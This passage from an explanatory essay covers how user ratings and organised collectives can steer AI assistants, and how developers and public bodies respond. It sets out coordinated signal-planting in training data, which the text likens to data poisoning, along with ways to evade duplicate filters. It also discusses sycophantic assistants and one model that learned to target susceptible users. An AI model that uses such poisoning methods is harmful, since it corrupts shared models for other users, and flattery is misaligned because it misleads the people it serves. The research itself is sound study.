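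People's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to AI. For *HorizonBench* (2026), 160 people rated six preferences related to a planned life event before the event and again two weeks after it. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Assistants can be slow to adapt to such changes. All 25 leading models in the benchmark sometimes answered according to a preference the user no longer held.

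Changes in users' personal lives probably do little to change a shared habit of the model, because they alter people's preferences in different ways. A new job makes one person want blunter answers, while a bereavement makes another want gentler ones. Across millions of users, these shifts largely cancel out, whereas a shared model influences everyone in the same direction. A public backlash like the one against GPT‑4o is more likely to change the model because it shifts many people's preferences the same way at once.

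## Can users organise to change a model?

Users can organise to change a model without waiting for a public backlash to shift everyone's feedback at once. A group, called a collective, can agree to change the data its members produce so that training gives them the model they want. Some collectives have formed on other platforms. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) mentions social media users who shared screenshots of harmful posts so that the ranking algorithm wouldn't promote the original posts. Delivery drivers have coordinated to raise their pay, and fans to promote their favourite artists.

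### What a small group can guarantee

Hardt and colleagues consider a company that trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) on its users' data. A fraction α of the users join a collective, and the rest behave as usual. Suppose freelancers on a job site want the classifier to label them as software developers. Each member of the collective adds an unusual character to their résumé and labels the résumé "software developer". If the classifier learns to associate the character with the label, anyone who adds the character will be labelled a software developer, whatever their skills.

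Success, S(α), is the probability that a randomly chosen person would get the label after adding the character. Hardt and colleagues prove that

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] · [((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)] · ξ

The first fraction is the number of ordinary users for each member. The other terms describe the data and the classifier:

- **ξ** (xi) is the most that the signal, here the unusual character, can already appear in ordinary data. If one ordinary résumé in a thousand contains it, ξ is 0.001.
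- **Δ** (delta) measures how strongly those ordinary résumés point to another label. It is the largest gap between the probability of the likeliest label and that of the label the collective wants, and it can't exceed 1.
- **ε** (epsilon) measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one for its training data. It is 0 for an ideal classifier and must be below 0.5.

This example assumes ξ = 0.001, an ideal classifier (ε = 0) and the worst case for Δ, which is 1. If 0.2% of users join, there are 499 ordinary users per member, and the collective is guaranteed to succeed at least 50.1% of the time. If 1% join, there are 99 per member and the guarantee rises to 90.1%. If ε were 0.2, the guarantee with 1% of users would be 83.5%.

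The rarity of the signal matters most. If a tenth of ordinary résumés already contained the character, guaranteeing a 90% success rate would take half of all users. The formula gives a minimum success rate, so a smaller group might still reach 90%, but it couldn't count on doing so.

Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on almost 30,000 résumés from a site for freelancers. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to predict up to ten IT skills from each résumé. Members of the collective placed a rare dash after every 20 words and changed the label. Altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés, or 0.5%, was consistently enough to control the model's prediction.

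When members could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the label they wanted. That was 1% to 5% of the whole dataset, depending on the job, and even then the label was often one of the model's predictions but not the top one. The spacing of the dashes hardly mattered. Shorter training made both methods less effective, which agrees with the formula, since a poorly trained model has a higher ε. The 2023 experiment used a much simpler type of model than today's assistants and a fixed set of résumés, and no company was trying to detect the changes.

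### Removing a habit is harder

A group that dislikes flattery wants to weaken a response that other users keep rewarding, so it can't rely on a rare signal. Hardt and colleagues also analyse this kind of goal, in which the collective wants the model to ignore some piece of information. For example, it might want an assistant to give the same verdict on a business plan whether or not the user sounds proud of it. With an ideal classifier, the guarantee is

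S(α) ≥ 1 − 2τ(1 − α)/α

where τ (tau) is how much that information changes the probability of a label in ordinary data, on average. If τ is 0.05, a collective of 10% of users has a guarantee of only 10%, and it would take half of all users to raise this to 90%.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, find the same asymmetry. A group can plant a new association on rare inputs, where there is hardly any competing data. To remove an existing association, the group has to outweigh the support for it in everyone else's data. Small groups are therefore much better placed to add a new behaviour on rare inputs than to remove an established one like flattery.

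### Sixty playlists

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied how fans could get a music service to recommend a new song. They used a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users, and trained it on playlists that US Spotify users created between 2010 and 2017. Each simulated fan added the song to one playlist and changed nothing else.

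Where fans placed the song in a playlist made a large difference. Nearly half the tracks in the playlists appeared only once, so a fan who put the new song right after a rare track could supply the strongest evidence of what should follow it. The service shows only its top suggestions, so strong links to a few rare tracks help the song more than weak links to many popular ones.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured amplification by dividing the share of other people's playlists that received the song as a recommendation by the share of playlists that the fans had altered. They write that as few as 60 playlists can achieve an amplification of up to 25, but their detailed results give that amplification for 0.025% of playlists, or about 250. With that many altered playlists, the model would recommend the song for about one playlist in 160. Groups of similar size that put the song in a random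 position, or always in the same one, had no effect.

Larger groups did better by putting the song just before tracks that were popular among their own members. With 2% of playlists, they reached an amplification of about 10, so the song appeared in the recommendations for roughly a fifth of all playlists.

The recommendations for everyone else changed little. In large collectives, each new appearance of the song displaced a relevant recommendation less than 15% of the time. The displaced songs came from artists of all levels of popularity, and the fans' own recommendations stayed as good as before. But the simulation included only one group of fans. If hundreds of groups did the same, their small effects on other artists would add up, and the groups would also displace one another's songs.

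No single fan has the information needed to find the rare tracks, but Baumann and Mendler-Dünner showed that a group could use play counts on Spotify's website to estimate which tracks were rare. Even though the counts were from 2024 and the playlists were much older, a collective with 1% of playlists achieved over 85% of the effect it would have had with perfect information. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) describes how members of a collective can pool their data to choose a strategy for influencing a classifier and estimate its chances of success. This may make larger platforms more vulnerable, presumably because the same share of users has more data to pool.

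### Mistakes and rival groups

These results assume that every member follows the plan correctly. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, work out what happens when some of them don't. Let α₁ be the share of users who follow the plan and α₂ the share who try but get it wrong. With an ideal classifier, the guarantee becomes

S ≥ 1 − (α₂/α₁) · P₂Δ₂ − [(1 − α₁ − α₂)/α₁] · ξΔ

where P₂ is the share of the mistaken members' data that contains the right signal, and Δ₂ is how strongly those data point to a wrong label.

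Suppose again that 1% of users join, but a fifth of them make a mistake. If they use the wrong character, P₂ is 0 and the guarantee falls from 90.1% to 87.6% because fewer members are helping. If they use the right character but all attach the same wrong label, the guarantee falls to 62.6% because they are working against the others.

Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with such mistakes. When 0.5% of users joined and the mistakes affected both text and labels, success fell from nearly 100% to below 60% at high error rates. Mistakes in the text alone did much less damage. A collective of 0.25% of users with a 10% error rate outperformed one of 0.5% with a 40% error rate, even though the larger one had more members who made no mistakes (about 60 résumés against 45). Training existing members can therefore help an organiser more than recruiting new ones. Karan and colleagues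 compare this to Ostrom's finding that small, homogeneous groups act together more easily.

Several organised groups can also act on the same model. Battiloro and colleagues analyse groups of equal size and find that the outcome depends on whether their goals are compatible. Suppose four groups each supply 2% of the data, and it takes 3% to outweigh everyone else. If all four attach the same label to the same signal, they count as one group with 8% and succeed. If they use unrelated signals, each has only its own 2% and fails. If they attach different labels to the same signal, they cancel one another out, and none is guaranteed to succeed, however large the groups are.

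Battiloro and colleagues tested their guarantees 60 times, using two types of classifier trained on synthetic and US Census data. Success fell below the guarantee in only two tests, both with a simple linear model that didn't suit the data. However, even though the groups together controlled 30% of the data, more than a quarter of the guarantees were too weak to rule out complete failure.

Groups that want different tones from an assistant would probably give conflicting feedback. People who ask for advice send similar prompts, so a group that wants candour and a group that wants warmth would give opposite ratings to the same kinds of answer.

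### From classifiers to assistants

None of these experiments trained an assistant on a group's ratings. A user's prompt roughly corresponds to the text of a résumé, and a thumbs-up to its label. But a freelancer can write any label, while a user can only rate the answers that the assistant happens to write, so users can't reward blunt answers if the assistant never gives any.

The closest evidence comes from Hillel and colleagues' experiment with one persistent simulated user. That user's ratings had much less effect when the model wrote its own answers. A group could supply far more ratings, and they would look less suspicious coming from many accounts. A group's effect may also depend on how the developer trains the model. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is true of collectives in general.

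Because so few people rate answers, a small group of users can supply a large share of the ratings. If ordinary users rate one message in a thousand, as they did with Meta's hearts, a group that sends 0.1% of the messages and rates every answer would provide about half of all ratings. On a service with a billion users, however, that group would need about a million people.

Changing the assistant's answer would take less effort on a question that divides raters evenly. If 1% of the raters switched sides, the earlier formula with β at 0.1 implies that the assistant would give their preferred answer about 60% of the time, up from 50%. If 5% switched, it would give that answer 88% of the time. But people who already prefer that answer are probably voting for it, so a collective would need to recruit people who don't rate or who currently prefer the other answer.

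Developers can also weaken a collective without meaning to. Meta, for instance, removed near-duplicate prompts from its training data, and members who all follow the same instructions tend to produce near-duplicates. Telling members to vary their wording may avoid the filter, but it gives them more chances to make the mistakes that Karan and colleagues studied. Developers also choose the participants in an A/B test at random, so a collective can't decide how many of its members take part.

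### Who would join?

A collective can solve the problem that one user has too little influence, but it has a free-rider problem of its own. Hardt and colleagues adapt Olson's theory to show this. Each member pays a cost c and gains S(α), the collective's level of success. Someone who stays out pays nothing and still gets a fraction γ (gamma) of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if S(α) − c > γS(α), which means

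S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

Suppose joining costs 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit. People will then join once success exceeds 0.4. In the earlier example with a rare signal, the collective is sure of reaching that level with about 0.17% of users, or 170,000 people out of 100 million. Until success reaches that level, members lose by joining, so somebody has to pay or persuade them. The collective then sustains itself, because everyone gains by joining.

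If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, success would have to exceed 2, but its maximum is 1. A more candid default would benefit everyone who uses the assistant, so γ is 1 and no amount of success makes it worthwhile for a selfish person to join. A secret phrase that makes the assistant blunt would have a γ close to 0, at least until somebody posted it online. So goals that depend on rare signals are the easiest for a small group to achieve and also give people the strongest selfish reason to join.

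People do join groups for other reasons, such as loyalty to an artist or the company of other fans. It also helps if taking part requires little sacrifice. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner limited each fan to one change to a playlist so that it would still be enjoyable. Rating hundreds of answers according to someone else's instructions is much less enjoyable.

The organisers have the most work to do. They must choose a strategy, write clear instructions and collect information from members. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner suggest that an app could handle this for playlists, but they didn't build one.

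Members also need some reason to believe that others are doing their part. Playlists are often public, so fans can check them, but ratings are private. A screenshot of a thumbs-up is easy to fake and shows only one click. The collective could test whether the next version of the assistant answers differently, but that might take months and wouldn't reveal who had complied. If the answers hadn't changed, it would be hard to tell whether members had skipped their ratings or the developer had filtered them out.

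### Who sees the call to join

Since assistants don't connect their users to one another, a collective has to organise somewhere else, often on social media. The platform's recommendation algorithm then affects how many people join. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (Chitiva and Hernández, 2026) models a platform that can't change what anyone posts but decides who sees each post.

In their model, people want to act on their own views but also to act like other people. Suppose someone would ideally put eight hours into a campaign but expects others to put in four. If both motives have equal weight, that person will put in six. If the platform then shows them posts by enthusiasts and they come to expect six hours from others, they will put in seven. The posts may also convince them that the cause matters more than they thought, which would raise the figure further.

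Chitiva and Hernández prove that collective action rises when more people see the posts of users who are inclined to act, and falls when more people see the posts of reluctant users. The total depends only on how many people see each post, not on who they are. A platform could therefore dampen a campaign by showing its supporters' posts to fewer people, without deleting anything.

The result depends on the model's assumption that users don't draw conclusions from what the platform leaves out, but real campaigners often suspect that an algorithm is hiding their posts. The model also excludes strategic posting, which is much of what campaigners do. It is a theory of political activity on social media, and the authors didn't test it on campaigns about AI. Still, it suggests a possible conflict of interest for a company like Meta, which runs both an assistant and the social networks where its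 users might organise.

### The campaign to keep GPT‑4o

When OpenAI launched GPT‑5 in August 2025, it removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because their work depended on the older model and others because they missed its warmth or had become attached to it. They posted complaints and appeals online, often with the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

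The campaign succeeded too quickly for training on ratings to explain it. OpenAI still had the old model and could make it available again without retraining. The remaining explanations are publicity and the risk of losing subscribers. Restoring the model only for paying users fits a concern about revenue, but it may also reflect the cost of running an extra model for everyone. Without figures for cancellations, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each consideration mattered.

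OpenAI removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that their feedback had influenced the personality of its newer models. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The 0.1% probably understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, since most users had free accounts without that option. But it suggests why the second campaign had less leverage, as fewer people still used the model after OpenAI had given them six months to adjust.

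The earlier backlash over GPT‑4o's flattery concerned an update that OpenAI had since withdrawn, so the two groups of protesters weren't arguing about exactly the same model. Still, anyone who judged what ChatGPT's users wanted from one protest would have reached a very different conclusion from someone who judged by the other.

### Strikes and boycotts

Users can also withhold their data or their money. On most assistants, a data strike means opting out of training. Users would also have to stop pressing the feedback buttons, since the main developers' opt-outs don't cover rated conversations.

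A strike by a random tenth of raters would hardly hurt a developer. On a question with 10,000 ratings, the typical random error would rise from 0.50 to 0.53 percentage points. A strike by people who share an opinion has more effect, but it moves the assistant away from that opinion. Suppose 60% of raters prefer candour and 40% prefer flattery. If half of the first group stops rating, flattery gets 57% of the remaining votes, and with β at 0.1, an assistant that began with an even mix would flatter people about 95% of the time. A data strike therefore makes sense for people who object to the company's use of their data, but not for people who want to change how the assistant answers.

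Boycotts pressure the company directly. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, first over OpenAI's political ties and then over its agreement with the US Department of Defense. OpenAI soon amended the agreement, but it was also facing criticism in the press, so the change can't be attributed to the boycott alone. The dispute was about OpenAI's conduct, and there is little reason to think it changed how ChatGPT answers questions.

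A boycott has the same free-rider problem as other collective action, since people who keep their subscriptions also benefit from any concession. But when there are good alternatives, people lose little by switching to a rival assistant, and the company can count cancellations more easily than it can interpret ratings. The drawback is that people who leave no longer rate the assistant's answers, so those who stay have more influence over it.

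### When is organised feedback fair?

Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because members are legitimately pursuing their own interests, but they acknowledge that it is technically close to data poisoning, in which attackers plant examples to corrupt a model. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that famous artists could use their method to become even more dominant, and that one person with many playlists could use it for private gain.

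A developer can't tell a good cause from a bad one by looking at users' ratings. If the low-income students in the earlier Pell Grant example organised and got the chatbot to mention the grant, the average benefit would rise. If a group of the same size, 20% of users, got the chatbot to promote its favourite football team, and each member gained two units of benefit while everyone else lost one, the average would fall by 0.4. Both groups might give the same number of ratings. The difference is in how much the issue matters to people, which the ratings don't record.

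A group's methods are easier to judge than its members' gains. Encouraging people to rate honestly is much like getting out the vote, and it can correct an imbalance, such as the shortage of ratings for candid answers in the earlier example. Telling members to misreport their preferences or use several accounts is harder to defend, because honest users lose influence without knowing it. Secrecy makes this worse, because others can't object to a plan or organise against it if they don't know it exists.

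Even honest and open campaigns can give an organised minority more than its share of influence. This matters most when the group wants to change the default for everyone. The people who campaigned for GPT‑4o mainly asked to keep an option that others could ignore, which had little effect on other users. If they had asked OpenAI to give every model GPT‑4o's personality, their enthusiasm would not have justified the change without evidence that other users wanted it too. Keeping an option can still harm the people who choose it, as Cheng and colleagues' findings on flattery suggest, but at least they choose it for themselves.

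## What can developers and public bodies change?

Developers decide which user reactions to collect and how much each one counts, so even an organised group of users depends on those decisions. Public bodies have less control, but they can set conditions for the products they buy and pass laws on what companies do with people's data. No available remedy addresses every problem, and some reduce one while making another worse.

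### Limits and weights

The simplest defence against one very persistent user is to limit how many of each person's ratings the developer uses in training. Suppose 20 people have each rated one answer about a little-used piece of software, and another person has rated 200. That person supplies 91% of the ratings on the subject. If the developer accepts at most three ratings per person, their share falls to 13%.

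The limit has to apply to each subject separately. Two hundred ratings are a negligible share of a large company's data, so a limit on anyone's share of the total wouldn't exclude any of them. Hillel and colleagues found that the number of such ratings mattered much more than their share. Meta's 3% limit on conversations with any one AI character wouldn't be enough here, for the same reason. But a limit per subject discards honest ratings from enthusiasts, who may know the software best, and anyone with enough accounts can get round it.

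Limits don't help when people rate some kinds of answer more readily than others. For that, the developer can weight the ratings, as in the earlier example where each rating of a comforting answer counted 20 times and each rating of a candid one 200 times. The correction adds random error, because a few ratings now have a large effect on the result. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size:

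(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, the 950,000 weighted ratings are only as informative as about 550,000 equally weighted ones. A developer can easily accept that loss on a common question. On a rare question, a single rating with a weight of 200 could outweigh all the others, which is the problem that limits are meant to address.

The developer also needs to know how often different users give ratings, since Morandi and Viswanathan's corrections worked poorly without this information. It could find out by asking for a rating in a random sample of conversations. The developer would then know whom it had asked, but many people would ignore the request, and weighting the ratings cannot recover the opinions of people who never answer.

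### Asking again later

Users usually give a thumbs-up within seconds, before they can tell whether the advice was any good. Developers could ask again a month later, when someone who sought advice on a business plan, for example, may have discovered its flaw. This would address the gap between how much an answer pleases users at first and how they judge it later. Giving some users' ratings more weight can't close that gap if nearly everyone's ratings lean the same way.

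Delayed ratings can give a much better estimate even though far fewer people would reply, as long as the people who reply resemble those who don't. Suppose immediate ratings overstate the appeal of flattery by five percentage points and delayed ratings overstate it by one. By the earlier error formula, a million immediate ratings have a typical error of five points, while 10,000 delayed ratings, 99% fewer, have a typical error of about 1.1 points.

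The evidence for delayed ratings is indirect, such as the regret some Claude users expressed. A business can also fail despite good advice, so later ratings depend more on luck. Waiting for them also slows down model updates. Cursor can retrain its model within hours, and a developer that waits a month for each rating may already have replaced the model that gave the advice. The developer must also keep the conversation linked to the user to ask about it later, which some users won't want.

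Companies already record whether people come back, which is one longer-term outcome. After withdrawing the GPT‑4o update, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but whether people return is a doubtful measure of satisfaction. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants were more willing to return to the adviser that approved of them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to training for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Usage figures can't show which time is beneficial, so somebody would still have to ask users.

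### An assistant for each user

Personalisation addresses the externality, since one user's taste for flattery no longer affects the others, but it leaves some disagreements unsettled. Under the Model Spec, the assistant can adapt its tone to cues in the conversation, but it should change its standards of truthfulness and objectivity only on explicit instruction. Users can't override the hard safety rules. Somebody still has to write those rules and decide how the assistant treats people who haven't expressed a preference.

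A personal assistant can also learn the wrong thing about its user. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how much effort it takes to correct one. In its model, the user decides deliberately whether to engage, but impulse determines how long they stay, and the system maximizes engagement. One example is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress.

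Suppose a candid conversation benefits the user by r_b and a flattering one by a smaller amount, r_a, but flattery holds their attention longer. A user who always accepts flattery gets r_a each time. A user who refuses it gets nothing from that conversation, but the system learns from the refusal and offers candour from then on. If γ (gamma) is how much the user values the next conversation relative to the present one, refusing pays only when

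γ · r_b > r_a

Shirali converts this into a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of conversations the user takes into account. To steer the system, the user needs a horizon longer than

r_b / (r_b − r_a)

If candour is worth 10 to a user and flattery 8, the user will reject flattery only if they look more than five conversations ahead. If flattery is worth 9.5, they must look more than 20 conversations ahead. A user who doesn't look that far ahead accepts the flattery, and the system keeps supplying it.

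A button that takes a little effort to press can make this easier. Suppose flattery holds people's attention twice as long as candour, and pressing a "less like this" button reduces the user's benefit by one unit. In Shirali's equations, the required horizon falls from 5 conversations to 3.5 in the first case, and from 20 to 12.5 in the second. The button lets users object to a flattering conversation without giving up all its benefit, and people who want flattery have no reason to press it.

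Other users still matter in Shirali's model because the system starts with a guess based on what most people want. If enough users want candour, the system offers it from the start and they don't have to refuse anything, so the burden of refusing falls on people with unusual preferences.

Shirali's results are purely theoretical, and they assume that users know what is good for them. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants thought the approving chatbot was objective, so they would have had no reason to refuse its answers or press a button. Personalisation can also hide harm from a developer that looks only at averages, as it did when Williams and colleagues' model learned to single out susceptible users. An explicit setting seems safer than inferring what users want from their clicks. Users choose once how they want the assistant to behave, and the developer can see what they chose.

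### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Where people must share one default, a developer could favour answers that appeal to groups who usually disagree. This approach, called bridging, addresses the problem of one side dominating because it is larger or rates more often.

The best-known example is Community Notes, a system on the social network X that adds context to misleading posts. Users write short notes and rate one another's notes, and X displays a note only if it gets support from people with different viewpoints. The system began as Birdwatch and opened to the public in 2021, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). The scoring model, which *Birdwatch* (2022) sets out, predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

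predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

If 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, the terms work as follows:

- **μ** (mu) is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- **i_u** is the rater's leniency. Someone who likes nearly every note has a high value, so their approval counts for less.
- **f_u · f_n** is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. It is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.
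- **i_n** is the note's helpfulness after allowing for everything else.

The system infers raters' viewpoints from the ratings alone. It finds the values that best fit all the ratings, so people who tend to agree end up with similar viewpoint numbers. A note appears publicly if i_n is at least 0.40. The system labels a note unhelpful if i_n is −0.08 or below, and notes in between need more ratings.

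Suppose there are two groups, with viewpoints of −1 and +1, μ is 0.3, and all raters have average leniency (i_u = 0).

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| First group (−1) | 90 ratings, all helpful | 50 ratings, 80% helpful |
| Second group (+1) | 10 ratings, none helpful | 50 ratings, 80% helpful |
| Share of all ratings that are helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint, f_n | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness, i_n | 0.2 | 0.5 |
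| Does X display it? | No | Yes |

For note A, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the first group and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the second, which matches the ratings exactly. Note A has the higher approval rate only because nine tenths of its raters came from one side.

A note rated by only one group needs a different safeguard. If everyone in the first group approves, their ratings are 0.7 above μ, and the note's helpfulness and its viewpoint could explain that equally well. The fitting procedure therefore penalises large values in proportion to their squares. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the penalty has a weight of 0.15 for helpfulness and leniency but only 0.03 for viewpoints. The fit with the smallest penalty attributes five sixths of the 0.7 to viewpoint, which leaves the note with a helpfulness of about 0.12. The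 group therefore can't get the note displayed on its own, however many of its members approve. The penalties would also slightly lower the two scores in the table, though note B should still pass.

In the *Birdwatch* evaluation, this method performed best at choosing notes that informed people and that a broad range of people found helpful. When Twitter (now X) displayed the selected notes, people who saw them were significantly less likely to reshare the annotated posts. This is encouraging evidence from a real product, but it concerns the resharing of misleading posts and doesn't show that bridging would improve an assistant's answers.

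*Auditing the Auditors* (2026) says the method also has a strict threshold, with notes that score below 0.40 staying hidden from the public. On the most divisive subjects, accurate notes may never win enough support from both sides. X also gives each person only one viewpoint number "to avoid overfitting" (mistaking random patterns for real ones), although it expects to add more as its data grow. One number can't fully represent people who agree about politics but disagree about other things, such as how blunt a note should be.

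Community Notes is also vulnerable to coordinated raters, who may get a partisan note approved if they can make their support look like agreement between opponents. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) studies this risk and lists some of X's defences, which include looking for cliques of people who rate together and holding back provisionally successful notes until more ratings arrive. But X publishes its scoring code, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) uses it to recalculate the notes' scores independently. Users of AI assistants can't run a similar check on how developers score their feedback.

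A developer could fit the same equation to ratings of an assistant, but would need many people to rate the same answers and a consistent label for each rater. A fixed panel could supply both more easily than ordinary users could. Bridging also does not correct a weakness that both sides share. If 90% of each group approves of flattery, a flattering answer gets a helpfulness of 0.6 in the example and easily passes.

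### Asking the public about the rules

Developers can also ask people directly what rules an assistant should follow. This puts the large decision to people, as Kahn's argument suggests.

The first major attempt to involve the public in choosing rules for an AI system took place in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that reflected the population's age, gender, income and geography. The organisers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilot participants had often submitted off-topic statements. Participants voted on possible rules using Polis, an online deliberation website, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

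The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275. Software then sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the organisers gave each statement a score for group-aware consensus. This is another form of bridging, which multiplies the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group agrees:

score = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

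A statement scores 0 if everyone in one group supports it and nobody in the other does, whatever the sizes of the groups. It scores 0.64 with 80% support in both groups, and 0.60 with 100% in one and 60% in the other, although the simplified Community Notes calculation would treat those two cases alike. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed just over 85% support in each group if both liked it equally. The organisers chose that number because it produced 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own rules, and they had no democratic argument for it.

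Anthropic has used rules from the public in place of human raters for part of a model's training. In its method, Constitutional AI, a model judges which of two answers better fits a written principle, and its judgements help train the assistant. According to Anthropic's post *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company trained one small model on the public's rules and another on its own. The two sets of rules overlapped by about half, and the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

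The publicly guided model and the comparison model did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The publicly guided model showed less bias in all nine social categories that Anthropic tested. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the issue positively instead of refusing to answer. This shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable, though both models were small and neither was Claude. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

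The organisers made many decisions that affected the result. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, merged similar statements and reworded the winning ones for training. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements on its own, and Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley* adds that the project took no money from the developers. But Anthropic ran the training and decided what to do with the findings. The company thinks it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same prompts, since some of the public's rules had little bearing on those prompts.

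The consensus score also removed the hardest questions. One rejected statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the public's rules did not settle which should come first. Bridging identifies what people agree on, so the developer still decides how an assistant behaves where they disagree.

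### What OpenAI did with its survey

OpenAI tested proposed rules on about 1,000 people before the update described in its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more ambitious exercise with around 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They ranked four answers to each prompt, where the best answer was a matter of opinion, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

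People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. If this figure counts pairs of answers, as seems likely, random choices would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training rather than the written rules.

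Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To find rule changes, OpenAI had a model propose changes and test whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. Separately, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher noticed subtleties the model missed, such as people's wish for an assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher's method would be hard to extend to many more people.

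OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), it revised its guidance on political content but declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and it postponed a decision on erotica. OpenAI had reasons to go beyond the survey, because participants judged single answers and didn't have to consider what would happen if millions of people could produce targeted propaganda. But OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final wording reflected what they had meant.

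OpenAI recruited people for its survey more carefully than a feedback button does and asked for their reasons, but they still chose between answers. This left part of the problem that the survey could have solved. The Polis participants had voted on general rules instead. That method also has a drawback, because people may endorse a rule without realising what it would mean in practice. Combining the two would probably work better. Participants could vote on a rule, see answers that follow it, and then vote again.

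Neither exercise gave the public power to bind the company. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec and that a group from across the company approves them. Public input is one source of proposals.

Anthropic's next major set of rules relied less on the public. Five people at the company wrote the constitution it published in January 2026, with Amanda Askell as the main author, according to VICE's *Claude's Creator Wrote a Constitution for Claude* (2026). Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that more than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including legal scholars, a California judge and a Vatican official. Expert reviewers can find problems that a survey would miss, but they don't represent users. thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that the document doesn't specify who must approve changes to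 it.

Writing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to avoid sycophancy, but Neerav Kingsland of the company's internal think tank said at a Harvard event that he wouldn't claim Claude always follows the document. OpenAI likewise warns that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with its Spec. If a reward for thumbs-up clicks conflicts with the rules, the public may get the rules it wants but still end up with a flattering assistant.

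### Choosing the raters, and paying them

A developer can recruit raters who reflect the population instead of correcting for which users choose to give feedback. This makes the feedback more representative, and paying the raters solves the free-rider problem by giving each of them a reason to take part.

Recruiting a representative panel isn't enough if the answers it chooses between are too similar. For example, if every answer opens with a compliment, even a perfectly representative panel can't vote for one that doesn't. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces the *Community Alignment* dataset that Meta released that year, reports a study of representative samples in five countries. People's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did.

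The researchers therefore prompted a model to write answers that differed from one another, which made it easier to learn preferences that standard methods had missed. Their dataset has almost 200,000 comparisons. They released it so that others could work out how to use it, and they don't argue that an assistant should satisfy every preference it can learn. A developer that averaged all the comparisons into one score would still face the problems of pooling.

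A representative sample can include too few members of a minority group to measure their preferences precisely. If a group makes up 5% of users, a representative panel of 2,000 has about 100 of its members, and an estimate of the share who prefer a given option has a typical error of up to five percentage points. Reducing that to two points takes 625 members, so the developer would have to recruit extra people from the group and give each of them less weight in the overall average.

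Paying raters is a modest expense by the standards of AI companies. At three minutes per comparison and $20 an hour, 200,000 comparisons would cost $200,000 in wages. A more serious drawback is that paid raters judge responses to other people's questions. Someone reading a stranger's business plan has less reason to want praise for it than the person who wrote it, which helps reduce flattery. But they also know less about what the writer needs.

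A data cooperative, owned by its members, would let users negotiate together over how companies may use their feedback. A similar cooperative in Switzerland, MIDATA, lets members choose which research projects can use their health records. A cooperative for AI feedback could ask for money, a say in the assistant's rules, or reports on how the developer used the ratings.

In the earlier example, a careful rating took a minute of a user's time, worth 33 cents, and gave all users together a dollar's worth of benefit. If the cooperative charged 50 cents per rating, its members and other users would all gain. But the developer would pay only if enough of the benefit came back to it through subscriptions. Payment also attracts people who rush through the work, so the cooperative would have to check its members' ratings.

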